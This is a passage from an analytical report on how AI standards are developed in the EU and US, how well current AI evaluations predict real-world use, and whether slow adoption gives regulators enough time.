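The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses similar stages. Its joint rules with the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2026) normally give members 12 weeks to vote on a proposal and 8 to 16 weeks to comment on a committee's draft. The enquiry stage lasts three months. ISO approves a draft if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

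A planning chart from ISO shows tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months for developing a standard. On the two longer tracks, translation, voting, revision and publication take about 13 months. Experts get the remaining time to write the draft, about 11 months on the 24-month track and 23 on the 36-month track. ISO cancels a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, though it can extend the deadline once by up to a year. This limit excludes time that laboratories spend checking a test against one another's results. The exception is sensible because a test is of little use if two laboratories get different answers from it.

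At a European Parliament meeting in March 2026, speakers said European standards take an average of eight years to develop. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC replied that the average was 6.1 years in 2024, and that the Commission's procedures took up about half of that.

For comparison with those averages, the first AI standard, EN 18286, was adopted on July 12, 2026 and recognized in law on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

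| Stage | Average in 2024 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares and adopts the request | 1.7 years | At least 1 year |
| Experts draft, countries comment and vote | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Submission, final checks and citation in law | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| Total | 6.1 years | At least 4.4 years |

(The averages come from two sets of data, so they don't add up exactly.)

EN 18286 wasn't slow by European norms. The drafting took the average time, and the Commission cited the standard within about three months, perhaps because its staff had been assessing drafts along the way. The Commission had set an unusually short deadline of 23 months for work that takes 37 on average. But EN 18286 is the best case, because it finished first and the experts had been meeting since June 2021, nearly two years before the formal request.

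### What held the standards up

The experts had to start before the law was final. The Commission sent its request in May 2023, but the final AI Act wasn't published until July 2024. In September 2024, 16 months after the request, the committee announced a milestone: all the requested projects had reached the drafting stage. That same month, CEN and CENELEC warned of "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025).

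CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 30, 2025. They had said that month that the work would run into 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The Commission still sent a new request on June 23, based on the final Act, with a deadline ten weeks later, on August 31, which they also missed.

That September the committee explained the delay to officials from EU governments, in slides that became the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Companies, researchers, consumer groups and others from more than 20 countries had to agree on them. The high level of interest also brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard.

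The order in which the drafts progressed supports the committee's account of how hard its work is, though a committee that is running late would be expected to stress the difficulty. The quality management draft came first. Many industries already have standards for quality management, and the experts mainly had to agree on how a well-run company keeps records, checks its work and assigns responsibility. The drafts that needed rescuing dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). To write a useful standard on bias, experts have to agree on how to measure it and how much is too much, both for a tool that ranks job applicants and for one that checks travellers at a border.

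Pouget and colleagues compare this with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content and a laboratory can check it. They doubt that the AI standards will contain similar limits, because AI is so varied and lacks food safety's long experience with particular products. Their doubt fits the stronger reading of the DeepMind claim, that tests depend on knowing how people use a technology. But it is weak evidence, because companies and campaigners also have opposing interests on bias.

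Another difficulty is that few people know both the engineering and the law. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (June 2026) that safety researchers think about how systems fail, while lawyers think about who is responsible and what rights people have. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. If nobody can effectively oversee the most accurate system, somebody has to decide which requirement takes priority, and the Act left that decision to the missing standards.

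In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up their AI standards. Under the plan described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If countries approved a draft at the enquiry stage, the two organizations would publish it without a final vote and save any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

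Several committee members objected that this would weaken consensus. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that the objectors included some of the key people in the work. A country could find a serious fault at the enquiry stage and still see it go into the published standard. But the enquiry remained open to every country, and a flawed first version may be better than none if a revision follows soon, as it did with the early electrical codes.

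CEN and CENELEC called the measures temporary, but part of them, direct publication after a successful enquiry, will become the default in early 2027 under their *Improving the EN Development Process*. A final vote will still take place if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry.

### What the first standard covers

The first result was EN 18286, which went out for public comment on October 30, 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard requires providers of high-risk AI to have a system for governing their work, controlling each stage of a product's life and documenting what they do.

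For a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, this could mean written procedures for testing the software, a named person in charge and records of complaints. An auditor can check that these exist, but can't use EN 18286 to determine whether the software rejects too many good applicants over fifty, because that would require a measurement and a limit. Good management makes a company more likely to find such a fault, so the standard should still be of some use, much as UL 4600 is for self-driving cars.

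### The law waits for the standards

Lawmakers had meant the main rules for high-risk AI to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before that date and postponed them. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and border control now have until December 2, 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The main reasons the regulation gives are that the standards were late and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies.

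Following standards is voluntary, so companies could legally have complied with the law without them. Lawmakers evidently thought this would be too expensive and uncertain to require, so the standards helped determine when the law would take effect.

The postponement will have effects after 2027, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. A company that begins selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the rules. This may not matter much for software that changes every few months, but some organisations keep the same system for many years.

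The new dates may also be tight. Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies should ideally have the standards a year before the rules apply, which now means by December 2026. With one standard recognised by late October, companies will probably have less than a year to prepare for the rest.

### Quicker routes

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission still hadn't requested any standards for them by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates. The Commission points companies to a code of practice instead. It appointed 13 independent experts to lead the writing, which began in September 2024. They published three drafts, took comments from nearly a thousand participants, including AI companies, and finished in July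 2025, a little over nine months after the writing began and about ten weeks late.

A company can use the code to show how it meets its duties, but following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The 2026 regulation says such codes have "limited legal effect". Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to test their most capable models for severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But each company defines its own risk levels and explains which it will accept. The experts probably finished sooner because they didn't have to agree on what those levels should be or which were acceptable.

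In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance. A law that took effect in January 2021 gave it two years to produce a framework for managing the risks of AI, and NIST published one in January 2023. Its staff wrote the framework and revised it after several rounds of public comment. A supplement on generative AI took nine months, from an executive order in October 2023 to publication in July 2024. The supplement lists 12 kinds of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. Neither document limits how much risk a system may pose.

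NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI both tests models and writes guidance. In July 2025 the White House told it to evaluate Chinese models, and ten weeks later it published results for several from the company DeepSeek. Testers can work that fast because they only have to report what they found. A standard has to work for people who didn't help write it, on systems its writers haven't seen. CAISI has worked on that problem too, and in January 2026 it published a draft guide to running and reporting automated tests of language models.

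Governments can also inspect the most capable models before release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access up to 30 days in advance. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

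The government acted within weeks, but as of early November it was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported. Without published criteria, a company can't know in advance what its model has to pass, and outsiders can't check whether officials judged two companies the same way. Even if the inspections prevent harm, nobody else can learn from them how to test a model.

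| Route | Time taken | Who wrote it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | 41 months from request to recognition | Experts from national standards bodies | Voluntary, but creates a presumption of compliance |
| EU code of practice | 9 months | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | Voluntary, with no presumption |
| NIST risk framework | 2 years | NIST staff | Voluntary |
| NIST supplement on generative AI | 9 months | NIST staff | Voluntary |
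| US access before release | In use within weeks, terms unpublished in November | Federal government | Voluntary on paper, though officials have also used export controls |

The quicker documents cover different subjects from the European standards, so the table doesn't show that the European standards could have been written in nine months. None of the quicker documents sets a measured limit that a system must meet, and whether today's tests could support such limits is a separate question.

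### Who decides what is acceptable?

Cofone mainly objects that, without standards, companies define compliance for themselves. Suppose a government agency buys an AI system to look for benefit fraud, and no standard limits how many innocent people it may flag. The agency or its supplier will write down what it considers reasonable. If the system later harms people, a court may have little else to judge it by, so that document can determine in practice what the law requires.

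Something similar happened in the Netherlands before the AI Act, and without a language model. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Cofone argues that a published limit on errors or a rule about human review could have forced an earlier correction. Either might have done so, but only if someone outside the authority had been checking compliance.

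The usual reply is that only the companies have the knowledge and access to write workable standards. Cofone partly agrees, because providers are closest to the systems and have the strongest reason to produce something usable. The ICC, a business lobby, goes further in *AI governance and standards* (2025), recommending "market-driven standards" that it says can reduce duplication and make regulation more coherent. Unlike most universities and charities, companies can also pay engineers to spend years on a committee.

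A slow public process doesn't keep companies from writing the rules. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, claims that experts from technology companies dominate the European standards bodies and that independent experts have little or no say. Pouget and colleagues report similar criticism. Company experts don't necessarily produce bad standards, since boilermakers helped write the American boiler code. But that code gave inspectors a formula they could apply to anyone's boiler.

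Cofone proposes a comparable test for AI rules. A regulator should be able to use them to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. Under US federal employment guidelines from 1978, for example, a hiring test generally needs investigation if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass, the ratio is 0.75, which is too low. Cofone points out that the guidelines date from the era of paper tests and don't fit AI hiring tools well. They still show how companies and regulators can divide the work. Employers supply the pass rates, because only they have the records, and federal agencies set the four-fifths threshold.

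## Do today's AI evaluations measure what happens in use?

Today's AI evaluations mostly do not measure what happens in use, because the great majority of published safety tests examine an AI model on its own. When researchers have studied people using the same models, the results have often been very different. Studies of use are becoming more common, but they are slow and expensive, and companies often release newer models before the results come out.

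### Three levels of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing AI at three levels. Capability evaluation tests the model and its parts, including its training data. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens to people who use it. Systemic impact evaluation measures effects on society, the economy and the environment. Each level adds context, but testers can work on all three at once.

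For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the levels could look like this:

| Level | What testers would do | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Give the model written cases and compare its answers with doctors' | Whether the model knows the right advice |
| Human interaction | Give people symptoms to ask about and record what they decide to do | Whether users end up with the right advice |
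| Systemic impact | Compare clinics and emergency departments before and after the chatbot spreads | Whether more patients get the care they need in time |

A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. A model may correctly identify a sudden, severe headache as a possible sign of bleeding in the brain, but that doesn't help a user who forgets to mention that the headache was sudden. A chatbot that helps most of its users could still overload emergency departments by sending in too many healthy people.

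Google DeepMind (2023) suggested that model developers should do most of the capability testing, companies that build products should study users, and outside groups should study effects on society. This division of labour makes sense, although outside groups often can't see how people use a product.

### What existing tests cover

The newest count of evaluations by level is almost three years old. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, collected more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 15, 2023. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of these took account of how people interact with AI, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. At least 84% therefore tested the model alone. The search covered only publications in English, and researchers have published many more evaluations since.

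Many of the tests were also narrow. Of the 95 that dealt with stereotypes and toxic content, 23% measured bias by checking whether a model linked certain jobs with men or women. A model could pass such a test and still be biased against old or disabled people. Two of the best-known tests of this kind, Winogender and Winobias, came from research on how computers work out whom a pronoun refers to. AI developers reused them as general tests of social bias, and researchers later applied the same idea to image generators.

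*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks without sorting them by level. It found that 170 tested only for known risks with preset triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests, and two tested for entirely unforeseen problems. In 166 benchmarks, the main result was a pass or fail rate, which counts a rude joke the same as instructions for making a poison. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those included a principled justification for their scale.

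Developers report little even about the model on its own. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It focused on topics that developers can assess without knowing how people will use the model, such as bias, privacy and energy use. The developers' reports covered these topics sparsely, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. In interviews, developers said that such reporting was a low priority unless it helped people adopt the product or a rule required it.

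Some tests involve people but don't study how they use a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that the participants usually rate a model's answers for harmfulness or accuracy. These ratings can't show what someone would do with the answers.

### When people ask the questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models at the first two levels. Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home and has to decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers first gave the full scenarios to the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of these models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

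| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, since only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. The models also made mistakes. When two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

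Tests without human users didn't predict these failures. The researchers gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of the human participants.

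The participants weren't ill, and someone in pain might describe symptoms more or less carefully than they did. The three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

### The hospital sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a program that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the program, which was an ordinary statistical model rather than a chatbot.

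Epic's fact sheet gave the program a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a program gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital published their own test, which found a score of 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

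They had examined the records of 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019. A press summary from NHLBI, a US government institute for heart, lung and blood research, gives the main figures:

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Sepsis cases the program missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Sepsis cases it caught | 843 (33%) |

The program raised an alarm in about 6,900 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis, so doctors had good reason to start ignoring the alarms.

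The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used clinical signs. The researchers also disregarded alarms that came after doctors had acted. Those late alarms matter because the program used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a program can look accurate by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one.

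Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of this first version. So some hospitals could match Epic's figures, but a hospital couldn't rely on them without testing the model on its own patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms, and hospitals could adjust it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, close to Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and beat the first version at every site. But when they set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The risk score needed to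 catch that share ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta.

This is the kind of calibration that improved crash tests, and it was slow. The Michigan study appeared three years after the first version, and the four-system study appeared four years after the second version. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Leaked and outgrown tests

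A benchmark can also lose its value without any change in how people use AI. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of a public test. A model can then score well by remembering them. If a fraction $c$ of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, its score will be

$$s = c + (1-c)\,p$$

where $p$ is the share of new questions it would answer correctly. A model that can answer 60% of new questions will score 72% if 30% of the test has leaked. Testers who don't know $c$ can't work back to the true figure.

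Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues wrote that benchmarks have a limited "shelf-life" for this reason. When they tested Gemini, they kept some prompts hidden from the team developing the model. Hiding prompts slows leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test is any good.

A benchmark can also stop being useful because models have improved at the tasks it tests. Suppose two models get 97% and 98% on a benchmark of 200 questions. The difference is two questions, which could easily be chance. The benchmark can no longer show which model is better, so researchers have to write a harder one. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues observe that researchers now build benchmarks expecting them to be much less useful within a few months. That leaves very little time to check whether the scores predict anything outside the test.

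Benchmarks can understate an AI system's capabilities as well as overstate them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that an incidental obstacle in the test environment may cause an AI agent to fail a benchmark task it could otherwise complete.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Leading models already beat experts on written tests about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that knowledge would help beginners in a real laboratory.

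The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without instruction from staff, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

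| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but participants with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than those without it. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

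Random assignment and blind assessment make this trial much stronger evidence than a written test, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

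The benchmarks had not measured how hard it was for novices to use the models. Unlike experts, the novices often couldn't spot a wrong answer or ask a better question, and for one task the models frequently gave them incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing it.

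Bean and colleagues found the same gap, but here it has the opposite meaning for safety. Test scores overstated the models' usefulness to patients in the medical study and to would-be attackers in the biology trial.

The models changed during the trial. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended, so they had little time to use either. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the companies had released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and it is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

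The same delay mattered less for the sepsis study because hospitals were still using both versions of Epic's program when the study was published. A slow study's usefulness depends on how long people keep using the system it tested. Findings about people may last longer. For example, beginners will probably still struggle to recognise some of a better model's wrong answers, even if it gives fewer of them.

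### What has improved

Researchers now widely acknowledge the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that some problems, such as an agent relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use, so testing before release is inadequate for finding them. It also says that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are limited and not standardised. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, likewise says that people often discover unexpected abilities and limitations after a system is in use.

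In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argue that tests should predict performance in real settings, testers should keep refining what they measure, and institutions should fund work that no single team can do. They add that generative AI is harder to test than most products because companies design it for open-ended use and the same request can produce different answers.

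Evaluators can build tests from records of what people ask AI systems. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with Claude by topic, so that staff can see patterns of use without reading each one. WildBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, takes its test questions from real conversations with chatbots. Such records reveal uses that nobody planned, but they usually don't show what the person did next.

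Yu and colleagues use such records to put test scores in proportion. They multiply the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

$$f = (1-r) \times q$$

Here $r$ is the refusal rate in a test, $q$ is the share of real requests that are of that kind, and $f$ estimates how often the model would answer one. They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of chatbot conversations called WildChat. Their inputs imply these results:

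| Kind of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Answered per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

(Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, but those don't follow from their own inputs.)

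The refusal rates are all fairly high, but the model would still answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm. A single answer about self-harm could lead to a death, so the larger number of answers doesn't make sexual content the greater danger. A full estimate of risk would also need to include how severe each harm is and how often an answer leads to it.

Monitoring after release can supply some of that information. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) used clinicians' feedback on a language model in daily use to predict which requests would get answers they rejected. Such work is still unusual in medicine. The paper cites a 2025 review of 519 studies of medical language models, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. Clinicians' approval is an imperfect measure, since a busy doctor may accept a wrong answer. *MonitrLLM* (2026) offers a broader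 approach, in which communities of ordinary users evaluate the models they use.

Other researchers have made the tests themselves more realistic. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes experiments in which an agent attempts a long, messy task, and people step in only if it hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing. The researchers read the agent's logs instead of relying on a single score. Because the experiments cover so few tasks, it is hard to say how often a failure would occur in general use.

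Some public test series now replace their questions regularly. LiveBench, launched in 2024, draws new ones from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. Fresh questions keep the scores meaningful for longer, but they still test the model alone. Tests with people are harder to update. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that realistic evaluations are often slow and costly, especially when they need many qualified participants. Repeating the biology trial for each new model would mean recruiting about 150 more beginners and giving them eight weeks in a laboratory.

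## Does slow integration give standard-setters enough time?

Slow integration gives standard-setters enough time for some uses of AI but not for others. It helps most when an organisation has to choose whether to adopt a system, can see the system's mistakes and bears the consequences. It helps very little when a few users, or a single capable model, can do serious harm. The extra time is useful only if someone uses it to collect evidence and write rules.

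### How far use can spread during drafting

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a committee starts work on a standard when use of a technology has reached 5% of its eventual level. On a logistic curve, the ratio of use so far to use still to come grows by the same factor every year. The ratio is 1/9 when use stands at 10% and 9 when use stands at 90%, so it grows 81-fold in between. If that growth takes $\Delta t$ years and drafting takes $T$ years, use rises from $p_0$ to $p_T$:

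$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times 81^{T/\Delta t}$$

At 5% use, the ratio of users to non-users is 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. If $\Delta t$, the time use takes to rise from 10% to 90%, is 30 years and the committee takes ten, the ratio grows by a factor of $81^{1/3}$, or 4.33, to 0.228. Use is then 0.228/1.228, or about 19%. If $\Delta t$ is six years and the committee takes four, the ratio grows by a factor of $81^{2/3}$, or 18.7, to 0.985, and use reaches about 50%. To finish at 19% use on the faster curve, the committee would have to take only two years.

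The level of use at the end doesn't show how much use took place along the way. With $N$ eventual users, the total during drafting is the area under the curve:

$$U = N\,\frac{\Delta t}{\ln 81}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_T}\right)$$

An eventual 100 million users would accumulate 105 million user-years during the ten-year drafting period and 87 million during the four-year one. Slow spread therefore leaves less to change when the standard is ready, but doesn't necessarily mean fewer people are harmed before then.

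Which kind of AI adoption matters depends on the harm. A chatbot can give someone dangerous medical advice in a single conversation, so what matters there is how fast AI use spreads. AI was already widely used when the EU recognised its first AI standard. Depth of use matters more when the harm comes from dependence, such as when a benefits office no longer has staff who can check a system's decisions. Most workplaces are still far from that level of dependence.

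The time available to develop a test for a particular model depends on how soon the company replaces it. If a company releases a new model every six months and a test takes 18 months to calibrate, the company will be three models ahead by the time the test is ready, however slowly hospitals and schools adopt AI.

### Why there may be enough time

Organisations tend to adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a system has to do minor tasks well before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, if a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Regulators can also step in as new uses appear. American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that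 automated trading may have contributed to.

The protection that slow integration offers depends on whom an error harms and how soon they notice it. Many hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis program before outside researchers exposed its errors, and the Dutch tax authority was slow to correct a fraud algorithm whose mistakes mainly hurt people outside the agency.

Shallow use limits harm more directly. A worker who uses AI to draft a few letters can check each one and easily go back to writing them without it.

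Starting early also risks writing the wrong standard. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can fix categories too soon. A law might label all AI in insurance as high-risk, whether an insurer uses it to reject claims or only to read scanned forms. Some rules for advanced models apply only above a certain amount of computing power in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that such thresholds may be less effective now that developers have improved models by giving them more computing power while they answer. Weidinger and colleagues expected mistakes of this kind when they made the DeepMind claim in 2024. They thought evidence would probably show some risks to be smaller than feared, and others to be larger or entirely new.

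### Harms that don't wait for integration

An attacker needs only one model that is good enough. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Users can remove such safeguards more easily from open-weight models, whose developers publish the files that contain the trained model. The developers also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a standard that comes out two years later won't change those copies.

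Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud, and often only the sender knows which, so they recommend better email filters, safer browsers and staff training. The advice is sensible, but slow integration makes it harder to carry out, because attackers can use a new model on the day it is released, while a hospital may need years to replace its old software.

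Consumer products can also spread without anyone's approval. Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, had tens of millions of users by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A small share of these users show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. Researchers need time to find out whether such changes last, especially in children.

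Social media raised a similar problem. Researchers still disagree about what it does to its users, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to act. When a vehicle fails, by contrast, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. A companion app could, like social media, reach most of its eventual users before there is agreement on what to measure.

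Small changes to a model can make earlier evidence unreliable too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company that wanted its companion app to seem kinder might make the same change and see nothing wrong in its usual tests.

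Integration is already fast inside the AI companies, where AI does much of the programming. These companies also have internal models more capable than their released ones, so outsiders may have had no chance to test the systems the companies rely on most.

Slow adoption is less reassuring when many organisations depend on the same few models. If a thousand organisations use the same model, each for a different task, a single fault could disrupt all of them on the same day.

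### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is hard to pick the right moment to control a technology. People can change it easily early on, before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they can see the harm, control is expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that this happens because a technology's effects usually become clear only after people have built it into products and daily life.

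*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so many other things depend on cars that changing them means changing much else as well, a situation Collingridge called entrenchment.

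Slow integration delays entrenchment, but it can also delay the evidence. If testers learn from use, they need enough of it to observe, and there may be no more in any given year when integration is slow. In the illustration, the two committees would have similar amounts of experience to learn from, 105 million and 87 million user-years. The committee facing slower integration would have more time to study that experience, and fewer organisations would have rebuilt their work around the technology. Extra years also make it easier to detect harms that take a long time to appear in each person, such as a gradual loss of skill.

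Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the remedies. The best known is to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find a mistake quickly and undo it, both at little cost. Collingridge favoured using many small units over a few large ones and keeping several technologies available. Collingridge saw long construction times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

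By these criteria, some decisions about AI are much easier to correct than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose files it has published. A hospital that keeps its old procedures during a trial can return to them, while one that has dismissed the staff who knew those procedures may not be able to. The hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on data centres are also a warning sign, because investors will want those buildings in use.

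Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires the kind of forecast Collingridge thought impossible. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Delay can also be worse than a mistake, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy suggests developing some options that are easy to correct, without requiring every option to be reversible.

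The objection is strong against a general rule but weaker where reversal is easy. A hospital can see the value of a trial with an end date without predicting exactly how a system will fail.

Croy also thinks most technologies fall between total ignorance of their effects and knowledge that comes too late. An engineer in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. The abstract of *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) also questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing at several stages. Tests during training take place while developers can still change a model fairly easily, but tests after release measure harm more accurately. Using both makes the dilemma less severe, provided the early tests give some indication of later harm.

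### The pacing problem

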